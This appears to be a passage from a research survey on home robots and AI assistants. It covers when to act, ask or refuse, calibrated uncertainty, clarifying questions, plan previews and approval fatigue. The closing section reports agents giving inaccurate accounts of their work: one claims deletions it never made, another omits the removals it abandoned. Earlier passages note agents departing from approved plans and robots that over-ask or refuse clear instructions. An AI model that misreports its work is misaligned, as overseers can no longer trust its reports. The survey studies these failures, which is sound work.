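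A safe plan can still lead to a dangerous movement. The step `move(cup, table)` looks harmless, but the arm may carry hot tea over a sleeping baby. Hou and colleagues point to tests in which a robot completes its task but breaks a safety limit on the way, which a success rate would not show. Checking a plan against fixed constraints helps only if the constraints cover the movement as well as the list of steps.

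Vision-language-action models can create a hazard without being asked to do anything. When Jang and colleagues gave their retrained version of GR00T an empty instruction, turning on the stove was one of the two tasks it completed most often, out of the ten in their kitchen. Filtering harmful instructions or checking written plans would not have prevented this, because the instruction was empty and there was no written plan.

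### Breakage, bystanders and stopping

A robot can't undo breaking a cup or putting salt instead of sugar in a cake. Some other mistakes can be reversed only if someone notices them soon enough. A robot that puts the milk in the cupboard can move it back to the fridge, but by evening the milk will have gone off. Mao and colleagues tested recovery from missed grasps and objects that the robot had knocked over, and the best system scored 44.2 out of 100. The test covers resuming the task but not replacing what the robot broke.

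Robots also affect people who gave them no command. In one of Aliasghari and Nejat's trials, a university receptionist asked the robot to make an announcement without saying which of two classrooms she meant. A wrong choice would have interrupted the people in the other room. At home, a toddler or a visitor may not know that the robot has been given an instruction or which way it is about to move.

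Stopping is usually the right response to confusion, but designers need to define what "stop" means when a robot is holding something. Jang and colleagues built a gate that compares the robot's first planned movement with the one it would make under an empty instruction, and keeps the arm still if the two are nearly the same. The gripper is open while the robot waits. This is fine at the start of a task, when the gripper is empty, but the same command halfway through would drop whatever the robot was holding. Keeping the gripper closed would be no better if it had caught somebody's sleeve.

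Even holding still can be difficult for a learned model. In the retrained GR00T models, tiny movements added up over 300 steps. One version typically drifted about three centimetres, and another between five and eight. That may not matter in open space, but it does if the robot has stopped with a kettle beside someone's hand. A robot carrying boiling water may have to set it down on the nearest clear surface before stopping.

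### Robots in people's homes

Little of this evidence comes from people who live with a robot. Researchers wrote or generated the requests, and the home was usually a simulation or a test room. Public counts of how often home robots misread their owners are scarce, so nobody outside the manufacturers can say whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low. Commercial robots may have safeguards that the bare models lack, but they also have to handle pets, clutter and half-finished sentences.

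Owners may also judge a robot's responses differently from researchers. Jang and colleagues count any movement after an impossible request as an error. But someone who asks a robot to fetch a missing book might well prefer that it go and look, and be annoyed if it refuses at once, particularly if she has seen it refuse tasks it could do. She would probably feel differently if it brought back another book or knocked over a vase while looking.

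Counting users' corrections, as Xiaomi did in its app, would probably miss many of a robot's errors. Someone who gets the wrong cup may drink from it without correcting the robot, and the manufacturer would then record a successful delivery.

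## When the system should ask instead of acting

A system that is unsure what a user wants can act on its best guess, ask the user, or do nothing. It should choose by weighing how likely each interpretation is against the harm a mistake would cause.

### When a guess is good enough

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out such a rule for the scheduling program Lookout. When a user opened an email, Lookout estimated the probability that she wanted to make an appointment from it. It could then fill in a calendar entry for her to check, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

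The simplest case has only two options, acting and doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Let C be the cost of acting when she doesn't have it, and M the cost of doing nothing when she does. Acting is a mistake only if she doesn't have the goal, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is therefore better when (1 − p) × C is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

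p > C / (C + M)

Horvitz writes the rule with utilities, which measure how good each outcome is. In his notation, C is u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) and M is u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), where A means acting, G means that the user has the goal, and ¬ means "not". If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should act when p is above one half. If wrongly deleting a folder is 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the system should be more than 99% sure before it deletes the folder.

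The threshold for acting also changes with the user's situation. It is higher when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted calendar window is more annoying then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because a lack of help is worse.

The system can also ask the user. A question interrupts the user even when the answer is yes, but it usually does less harm than a wrong action. Suppose that wrongly acting does 10 units of harm, wrongly doing nothing does 4, and a question does 1 whatever the answer. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Asking is better than doing nothing when 4p is more than 1, or p is above 0.25. Acting is better than asking when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, or p is above 0.9. The system should therefore ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.9. If it couldn't ask, it would act when p was above about 0.71 (10/14). If a question did 3 units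 of harm, asking would never be the best choice, because doing nothing would do less expected harm when p was below 0.75, and acting would do less when p was above 0.70.

Sometimes the system can avoid both asking and guessing by doing less. When Lookout couldn't identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An agent that is unsure which photos are unwanted could move the likely ones to a labelled folder instead of deleting them.

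### Four kinds of request and three responses

A robot needs a finer rule, because an instruction can be wrong for it in several ways. CATWAY, the decision rule that Derner designed for robots, distinguishes clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions. The robot can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and each combination has a cost:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
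|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave. The robot's software estimates that the instruction is clear with probability 0.80, ambiguous with 0.15 (there may be a second bowl), infeasible with 0.03 and unsafe with 0.02 (the bowl may be metal). The expected cost of each response is the sum of its four costs, each multiplied by the probability of that condition:

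- Execute: 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.03 × 3 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.24
- Ask: 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.87
- Refuse: 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 0 = 3.65

Asking has the lowest expected loss, so the robot asks even though it estimates an 80% chance that the instruction is clear. The difference comes from the 2% chance of danger if the bowl is metal. If the robot could rule that out and those two percentage points went to "clear", the expected loss would be 0.84 for executing and 0.85 for asking, so it would go ahead.

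The calculation is simpler when the instruction can only be clear or unsafe. If p is the probability that it is clear, the expected loss is 20 × (1 − p) for executing, p + 2 × (1 − p) for asking and 4p for refusing. Executing has a lower expected loss than asking when p is above 18/19, or about 94.7%, and refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when p is below 2/5. The robot therefore asks when p is between 40% and 94.7%. If the instruction can only be clear or ambiguous, the robot needs to be only 5/6 (83.3%) sure that it is clear before acting, and refusing is never the best response.

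When all four conditions are possible, the robot acts only if the probability of "clear" exceeds the sum of five times the probability of "ambiguous", twice that of "infeasible" and 18 times that of "unsafe". An owner can change these weights by changing the penalties, without retraining anything. Raising the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction from 20 to 100 moves the 18/19 threshold for acting to 98/99 but doesn't change the threshold for refusing, so the robot would ask more often without refusing more often.

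### How well the rule worked

Derner tested CATWAY with three small language models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each with and without a short reasoning step. To estimate the probabilities, the software prompts the model ten times to say which of the four conditions applies, and once to score how ambiguous, infeasible and risky the instruction is. A statistical formula fitted to 432 labelled household instructions then combines the answers.

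The table gives the average cost per instruction, using the costs above. Derner used the same formula for the two robots it had not been fitted to, one in a factory cell and one making deliveries in a research building, and for a set of smart-home instructions from other researchers.

| Method | Household | Two other robots | Smart home |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
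| Model plans without a safeguard | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prompt for a one-word decision | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

CATWAY was compared with three other methods, using six versions of the models. It did significantly better in all 18 household comparisons, but in only nine of 18 for the other robots and ten of 18 for the smart home. It also needs eleven answers from the model for each decision, while the other methods need one. A version that needs two answers scored 0.33, 0.07 and 0.13.

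CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any version of the models. Several of the simpler rules also executed none. The prompt that states the costs led to four unsafe executions in 852 decisions, which is too few to show that CATWAY is safer than that prompt.

The evidence is also preliminary. It comes from a preprint by a single author, who chose the costs by hand and settled on the range of designs to compare after seeing test results. The test covered only decisions about written instructions, so no robot moved, and the people's replies were scripted. CATWAY kept its lead over the three other methods on the household and robot instructions when Derner tried ten different sets of costs, which makes the choice of costs less of a concern.

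### KnowNo and the calibrated cut-off

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, took a different approach. Their system, KnowNo, doesn't put a price on mistakes. Its user chooses how often the robot may fail, and the system asks enough questions to keep to that limit. For the bowl and the microwave, it works like this:

1. A language model receives a written description of the scene and the instruction. It writes four different candidate actions, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The software adds a fifth option for an action not on the list.
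2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. (Scoring whole sentences would put longer ones at a disadvantage.)
3. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit on errors. The team collects N scenarios in which it knows the right action and, for each one, subtracts the model's score for that action from 1, so a high value means the right action scored poorly. The team then sorts the values from lowest to highest. If ε is the share of failures the user will accept, the quantile q̂ is the value in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, and the cut-off is 1 − q̂.

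With 400 scenarios and a limit of 15% failures, the position is 401 × 0.85, or 341 after rounding. Suppose the 341st value is 0.78, so the cut-off is 1 − 0.78, or 0.22. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else less than 0.10, both bowls pass the cut-off and the robot asks. For a user who accepts 25% failures, the position is 301. If the 301st value is 0.65, the cut-off rises to 0.35, only the plastic bowl passes, and the robot puts it in without asking.

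The method works because the value of a new scenario from the same source as the 400 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and in those cases the right action is among the options that remain. An unlucky set of 400 scenarios could still give a worse result, so Ren and colleagues made the limit slightly stricter, so that the 85% rate holds for 99% of sets. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on the lowest score that the right action receives at any step.

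The argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A poor model gives the right action low scores, which lowers the cut-off and leads to more questions. In a test with kitchen tasks, KnowNo reached its target with both PaLM 2 and the weaker GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the right action will be among the remaining options often enough to meet the target. For the task to succeed, the person must also choose correctly, the description of the scene must be accurate, and the robot must manage the movement. On a real robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo reached the right plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without asking any questions, it would have had the right plan in 62% of trials and completed 51% of the tasks.

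In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model then picks the description that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If several descriptions remain after calibration, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, clarifying the instruction would be useless, so the robot asks the person to guide it through the task.

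KnowNo's guarantee also holds only on average, so a robot that keeps to a 15% limit could make most of its mistakes with metal bowls and hardly any with mugs. The rule treats both mistakes alike, but Derner's table assigns one four times the cost of the other. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) similarly distinguishes KnowNo's coverage guarantee from a policy that minimises costs.

The guarantee no longer applies when conditions change. Suppose the team calibrates the robot in a kitchen with two or three mugs, but its owner has twelve. The model then spreads its scores over more candidates, and the right mug may fall below the cut-off in three cases out of ten. The cut-off stays at 0.22 because nothing in the procedure detects the difference. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests when robots should request help, treats even unfamiliar objects or objects in new positions as outside the conditions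 under which the guarantee formally holds. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that training and calibrating on deliberately altered scenes can make the detection of robot failures more robust to such changes.

A rule that loses its guarantee doesn't always perform badly. Derner included a rule modelled on KnowNo in the CATWAY tests and calibrated it only on household instructions. Its cost was 0.40 on those instructions, higher than CATWAY's, but 0.05 for the other two robots and 0.11 for the smart home, about the same as CATWAY's.

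### Why confidence is hard to measure

All these rules need an estimate of how sure the model is. KnowNo uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, but these are often unavailable for commercial models. A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Models vary widely in the quality of their stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked them to state the probability that each answer was right. Models were ranked by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Someone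 who guesses among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Five models did worse than that, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model but one of Google's newest, which scored 0.367.

This is a problem in homes, where the need for a quick response favours small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found an even larger gap between confidence and accuracy in the models it tested. They answered 16% to 29% of hard ten-option questions correctly, but their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models have a fairly accurate internal signal of whether they are right, but their stated confidence hardly follows it. Developers can use this signal only if they have access to the model's internal numbers.

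Another weakness of repeated answers is that they rarely disagree. In Derner's calibration data, all ten answers were the same for 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model. Ten matching answers shouldn't count as certainty, so the software adds a small number ν to the count for each condition. If all ten answers are "clear", the probability of "clear" becomes (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and each other condition gets ν/(10 + 4ν). With the weights from the table of costs, the robot acts only if 10 + ν is more than 5ν + 2ν + 18ν, which means ν must be below 5/12.

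When Derner fitted ν to the household data, it was above 5/12 for two of the six model versions. A robot that relied on these votes alone would ask about every instruction that its model unanimously called clear. For Gemma without reasoning, asking was somewhat justified in the household test, because 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. With the other two robots, all 42 were right, so the questions would have been unnecessary. CATWAY avoids the problem by combining the votes with the scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

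### Misreadings that raise no doubt

The 38 wrong votes point to a problem that a better threshold can't fix. A model that misreads an instruction the same way ten times appears certain, so a robot that follows a rule based on that certainty will act instead of asking.

Ambiguous requests are especially likely to produce this kind of false certainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) shows that when a question has several meanings, a language model settles on one and answers that. Its repeated answers agree with each other, so the usual measures give a low uncertainty. For example, a model might interpret "clear my notifications" as a request to delete them every time, and never as a request to archive them.

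A system may also ask the user a question that won't help, because its answers can vary when the model lacks knowledge, even if the request has only one meaning. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore proposes that a system list the plausible readings of a request and measure its uncertainty over them before it produces any answers. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that six measures of uncertainty predicted a model's errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. Telling the prediction system which questions were ambiguous improved its results. Both papers study question answering, and controlling a home may raise other difficulties.

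*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five tasks in which the instructions were ambiguous or contradictory. "Finalize" could mean saving or sending, and "clear" could mean archiving, deleting, publishing or resolving notifications. None of the models flagged the problem to the user in any of the five tasks. Some chose the less risky reading, which *AgentAbstain* calls "safety-by-luck", because a model that hasn't detected the ambiguity may choose a riskier reading next time.

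Unstated limits are even harder to handle because, as the AM-Bench experiment showed, agents rarely ask about them. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend that users specify which data the agent may open, what it may do with them, and which changes need approval before handing over a task. For example, permission to look at a report should not imply permission to open the records behind it. Users should also say whether they want a diagnosis, a proposed change or a completed change. The team didn't test this advice.

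### Which question to ask

A system that detects missing information can still waste the user's time with a vague question. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes agents that detected a gap but asked only "Can you provide more details?", which gave the simulated user nothing to respond to. Others wrote down an assumption, such as that the data was sorted, and carried on.

A good question should rule out as many candidates as possible. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) quantifies this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For N equally likely objects, the entropy is log₂ N bits. A question's information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

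Suppose there are four cups on a table, two red, one blue and one white, and the user is equally likely to mean any of them. Before the robot asks a question, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it asks about colour, half the time the answer will be "red", which leaves two cups and 1 bit. Otherwise the answer identifies the cup. The average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits, so the question gains 1.5 bits. If three of the cups are ceramic and one is glass, a question about the material gains only 0.81 bits. If all four are the same size, a question about size gains nothing.

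The user must also be able to answer the question. Terashima and colleagues asked 1,200 people to look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's features by how memorable they were and how useful for telling the object apart from others. Text came first for books, drinks and sweets, colour for cups and bins, and shape for soft toys. Size came last for every type of object. When two features are equally good at separating the objects the user might mean, the robot asks about the one that people rank higher.

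In a test with 120 photographed scenes, people's answers to questions about which object they wanted led to the right object in 88.5% of cases with this method, compared with 79.4% when the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, worded its question freely and 73.7% when it had to choose a single feature by itself. People also rated the method's questions as the easiest to answer, perhaps partly because they listed the options. In the example with books, the method produced "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?", while the question from the model choosing a feature by itself asked only which colour the person wanted. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the list from that of the chosen feature. It also tested only a first question, used scenes in which one good question was enough, and left out objects that the model had failed to detect.

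Information gain gives every mix-up the same weight, however serious it is. If the candidates are two plastic bowls and a metal one, the robot should ask about the material before asking which plastic bowl the user prefers. Derner gives a condition that includes the harm. A question is worth asking if its own cost plus the expected cost of mistakes after the answer is less than the cost of the best response without it. In the microwave example, the best response without a question was to execute the command, at a cost of 1.24. If every question costs 1, the robot should ask only if the expected cost of mistakes after the answer is less than 0.24. A vague question is unlikely to meet that condition.

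Whether users can answer the system's questions matters even more for more complicated tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which missing details affect whether software tasks succeed and which questions users can answer, then used the findings to train a model to ask questions.

### How many questions are too many

Being able to ask the user questions can greatly improve how well an agent handles ambiguous instructions. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, the agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions but none with ambiguous ones, because it had no way to ask. A less skilled agent that could ask did better on the ambiguous tasks than the strongest agents that couldn't ask.

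A system should be judged by whether it asks at the right times, not by how often it asks. An agent that asked about every request would catch all the vague ones but would be too annoying to use. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to clarify requests, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84% of all cases. Other methods asked roughly as often but chose correctly much less often.

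CATWAY sometimes asks a question or refuses even when an instruction is clear. On average it executed 72% of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% for the prompt that asks for a one-word decision. Someone who gives a robot 30 clear instructions a day would meet about eight questions or refusals instead of two or three. The real number may be lower, since many of Derner's clear instructions came from pairs in which a small change makes the instruction ambiguous or unsafe. Still, most people would find eight a day tiresome, and they might start to answer without thinking or go back to using the wall switch.

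CATWAY's table gives every question about a clear instruction the same penalty of 1. In a home, the tenth question of the day is probably more annoying than the first, and a question spoken aloud at midnight may wake a child. Designers could raise the penalty in such situations. If they double it, the robot needs to be only 5/7 (71%) sure that an instruction is clear rather than ambiguous before it acts. That threshold is too low for choosing a medicine, though reasonable for choosing a mug.

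Lookout also chose when to ask. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before opening the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, and Lookout adjusted its wait before offering help to match. If the user ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a time that depended on how likely she was to want the service. A home assistant also has to allow for silence, because the user may have left the room, and it should treat silence as a refusal when the action is hard to reverse.

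### Learning from the answers

A system that remembers answers can ask fewer questions. Lookout started with about 1,000 example emails, half of them relevant to the calendar, and collected more as it was used. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, the program stored it as relevant. Users could decide when to retrain the program on the new examples and could set the thresholds for asking and acting.

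Ren and colleagues suggest that a home robot could collect its calibration scenarios by having its owner tell it what she really wanted. That would match the calibration to her kitchen, but she would have to give a lot of answers. The researchers used 400 scenarios, which took them an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

Yuan and colleagues' robot learns from demonstrations. When none of its movements would work, a person guides it, and the software trains a small correction that it adds to the original movements. Guiding the robot takes far more effort than answering a question, so the robot should ask for guidance only when an answer wouldn't help.

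A system that learns from a user's answers should still ask again when a mistake would matter, because an answer, like any stored preference, may not hold on another day or for another person. Retraining also changes the model's scores, so a cut-off calculated beforehand may no longer be right.

Derner suggests that operators track how often people confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it. If that share rises, the robot is probably asking too often. The measure needs no labelled data, but nobody has yet tested it in use. It also can't show when the robot asks too rarely, because a robot that confidently misreads an instruction doesn't ask about it.

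## Showing the user what is about to happen

When an assistant confidently misreads a request, the user can't find the mistake unless the assistant shows her its interpretation. The assistant has to do this before acting if she is to prevent the damage.

### Five forms of preview

An assistant can announce an action and carry it out unless the user objects (implicit confirmation), or wait for the user to say yes (explicit confirmation). It can also list the planned changes, run the plan in a simulation, or display the path a robot will take.

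| Form | Example | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit confirmation | "Turning off the bedroom lamp" | A misheard room or device | Which of two bedroom lamps the assistant has chosen |
| Explicit confirmation | "Delete the folder Holiday 2019?" | A wrong target or operation | What the folder contains |
| List of planned changes | The steps for sorting photos, with file names | Wrong targets and values, steps nobody asked for | Anything missing from the list |
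| Simulation | A heating rule applied to last week's weather | Wrong timing, conflicts between rules | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Display of a robot's motion | A route projected on the floor | A wrong object, a path too close to a glass | Whether the cup is full, how hard the hand will grip |

Implicit confirmation works only if the user can object in time. This is not a problem with a lamp, but it is too late to object once an email has been sent. The system must also respond to "stop", and Yue's mail agent did not.

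A list is easier to check if it gives effects instead of commands. In the photo plan, one missing word in a file path was the only difference between a harmless clean-up and the loss of every picture. A user would be much less likely to overlook "Delete 12,400 photos". But if the assistant has left the fan-light out of a list of kitchen lights, the user will notice only if they remember that it exists.

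A simulation can show the effects of a rule over time. Simulating the heater's temperature rule over a typical working day would show ten hours of heating in an empty house, which few people would work out from the rule's wording. However, a simulation is only as accurate as its model. If a simulation had treated the 614 junctions as ordinary folders, the developer who lost 48,000 files would have seen a harmless preview.

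A robot can show its route on the floor or a ghost image of its arm on a tablet, so its owner can see, for example, which cup it is about to pick up. This is harder when a vision-language-action model controls the robot, because these models don't plan the whole path in advance.

### Reading back the words or the command

If the user says "turn off the light in the bedroom" and the assistant replies "turning off the light in the bathroom", she can tell that it misheard her. But if she means only the ceiling light and the assistant takes her to mean the bedside lamp as well, repeating her sentence won't reveal the misunderstanding, because the same words fit both interpretations. The reply "turning off the ceiling light and the bedside lamp" would reveal it.

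The problem is worse with standing rules. The read-back "I'll turn on the heater when it is cold and you are home" fits all three versions of the heating rule. A useful one would be "I'll turn it on when you arrive, if it is below 5 degrees, and leave it on until you turn it off".

The read-back should therefore come from the command the machine is about to run. If a language model writes it from the conversation instead, it may just paraphrase the request, and the user will approve that paraphrase while the device does something else.

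### When nearly every prompt is needless

Suppose a system misinterprets 2% of commands and asks the user to confirm its interpretation every time, and the user catches 70% of the errors. Out of 1,000 commands, the system misinterprets 20 and the user stops 14, so six go through. Confirmation reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.6%, but the user has to answer 1,000 prompts, 980 of them for commands the system interpreted correctly.

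She probably would not keep catching 70%. People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Some of the best measurements come from permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the figure alone is weak evidence, because a user who caught every error in the example above would still approve 98% of prompts.

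In a more informative, controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code, and in each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would explain this drop, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the later group may have contained more careless people.

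The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so people who were might catch more. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The result is still hard to dismiss because the testers were professionals and the commands were clearly dangerous. At a catch rate of 13.6%, users answering the 1,000 prompts in the example would stop about three of the 20 misreadings.

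Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some time switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and describe the work as a whole. But users can also reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how often they detect errors.

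### Turning code back into plain language

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) built a spreadsheet system that shows the user how it interpreted her command, using a method they call grounded abstraction matching. The user types a request, a language model writes a short program, and the system runs it without showing her the code. Separate software then describes the program in numbered steps in ordinary English, which she can edit and run again. Because fixed rules produce the description from the code, it can't merely repeat what she typed.

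In their example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for the average length of their missions. The steps show that the program divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. STS is the label for Space Shuttle flights, so the program doesn't count any other missions. Astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle get an empty cell, which she would notice. But Joseph Acaba, with 3,307 hours over one Shuttle flight and one Soyuz flight, gets an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. That number doesn't look wrong, but she can find the error by reading the description of the steps.

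Liu and colleagues compared this system with one that advised users to break a task into steps and specify the kind of result they expected. All 24 participants solved all three tasks. Those with the read-back took 33 minutes on average and the others 28, a difference that could be due to chance, and the two groups reported similar workloads. Judging by what participants said and did, those with the read-back better understood what the system could do and how to phrase requests for it. More than half of the participants had at least moderate programming experience. The study didn't measure how often participants caught a wrong description.

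The descriptions also had to work as commands, so the wording had to suit both the user and the model. The model handles "string", the programmers' word for a piece of text, well, but most other people don't know that meaning, so the team used "text". When they sent the descriptions back through the system unchanged, the results matched the original ones about 85% of the time. In the other cases, a user who corrected one step might find that another part of the result had changed too.

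*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to temporal logic, the notation for standing requirements. It translates a sentence into a formula and shows which phrase produced which part. The user can correct one part and have the tool translate the sentence again. The tool also runs each translation several times and offers the less frequent versions as alternatives.

In one case the tool mistranslated "whenever a holds, b holds as well". A household equivalent is "whenever the window is open, the heating is off as well", which should become G(window open → heating off). The tool's version corresponds to G(window open ∧ heating off), which requires the window to be open and the heating off at all times. Changing the part that translates "as well" fixes the whole formula.

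The tool translated 16 of 36 test sentences correctly without help and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. The remaining five needed translation by hand. However, five experts had written the sentences, and the people correcting the formulas knew what each one should mean. A homeowner who can't tell → ("implies") from ∧ ("and") would gain little from seeing which phrase produced which symbol. A question about a concrete case might help her more, such as "If the window is shut at noon, is that allowed?"

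*Enhancing smart home interaction through multimodal command disambiguation* (Calò and De Russis, 2024) describes a tool from the Politecnico di Torino that avoids notation by showing alternatives. GPT-4 decides whether a household command is ambiguous. If it is, the tool offers three readings, as short texts or generated pictures. For "make the room cozier", the user might choose among three pictures of the room. An advantage over a yes-or-no prompt is that users have no "yes" to click by habit, though they may still pick the first option.

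GPT-4 gave 70% of the 55 commands the same classification as people did, and it mostly erred by calling clear commands ambiguous. Thirteen participants then rated how well the interpretations they were shown matched their intent. Interpretations shown as pictures scored 3.92 out of 5 and those shown as text scored 3.88, so neither format had a real advantage. Most participants were computing students or software engineers, and all of them worked through a fixed list of commands, so they were partly judging someone else's intent.

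Light and colour are easy to show in an image, but heat and sound have to be described in words. One participant commented that the system was going to raise the temperature in a kitchen that already gets warm, and another wanted a relaxing room without music.

### Do people notice a wrong plan?

Dijkstra expected that readers who know the problem but not programming would be satisfied when they recognised familiar words. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something close to this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan in plain English for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

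The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor intervene in the steps.

| Task | Plan | Did not trust the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 11% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 21% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 10% | 44% |
| Changing an alarm | Correct | 6% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 13% | 98% |
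| Trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

Participants distrusted the flawed plans barely more often than the correct ones, but the comparison is not entirely fair to them. The credit card plan differed from the experts' version but still worked in most runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan always failed because it put two exchanges into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. Participants had learned that rule in a short tutorial, and the plan looks fine to anyone who doesn't know it. Such flaws are realistic, since lay users seldom know the technical rules of the agent they are checking.

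The trip shows a different limit, because its plan was correct but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. Another group, which could approve or change each action, succeeded 23% of the time, which is better than 6% but still poor. Letting people edit the plans helped a little with the currency exchanges and made the three good plans worse. Editing also made the work more demanding and frustrating.

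Current agents write better plans than GPT-3.5, which is an old model, but this doesn't make people better at finding the remaining errors and may make them less inclined to look. In interviews and observations with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe having checked an agent less carefully but might not notice at the time. Few studies have directly measured whether lay people catch wrong plans in their own homes.

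Watching an agent work is not an easy substitute for being shown what it is about to do. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operated websites, with each agent's written plan displayed beside its live actions. They had to divide their attention between the two, and they focused on the path the agent had chosen and overlooked the rest of the page.

An approved plan is also useful only if the agent follows it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 6,623 accounts of agent failures from Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Because these are complaints, they don't show how often agents do this. In a follow-up survey, the failures that 73 experienced users rated most serious were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

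### "Done"

When a lamp is in another room, the assistant's report may be the user's only way to tell whether a command worked. In 10.3% of the accounts that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't.

An agent's report can mislead the user about what it has done. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents under pressure, describes Gemini 3.1 Pro being asked to clear out a Gmail account. It used up its query allowance and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. In a music task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the required songs, gave up on the removals, and mentioned only the additions. The second report is harder to catch because everything in it is true.

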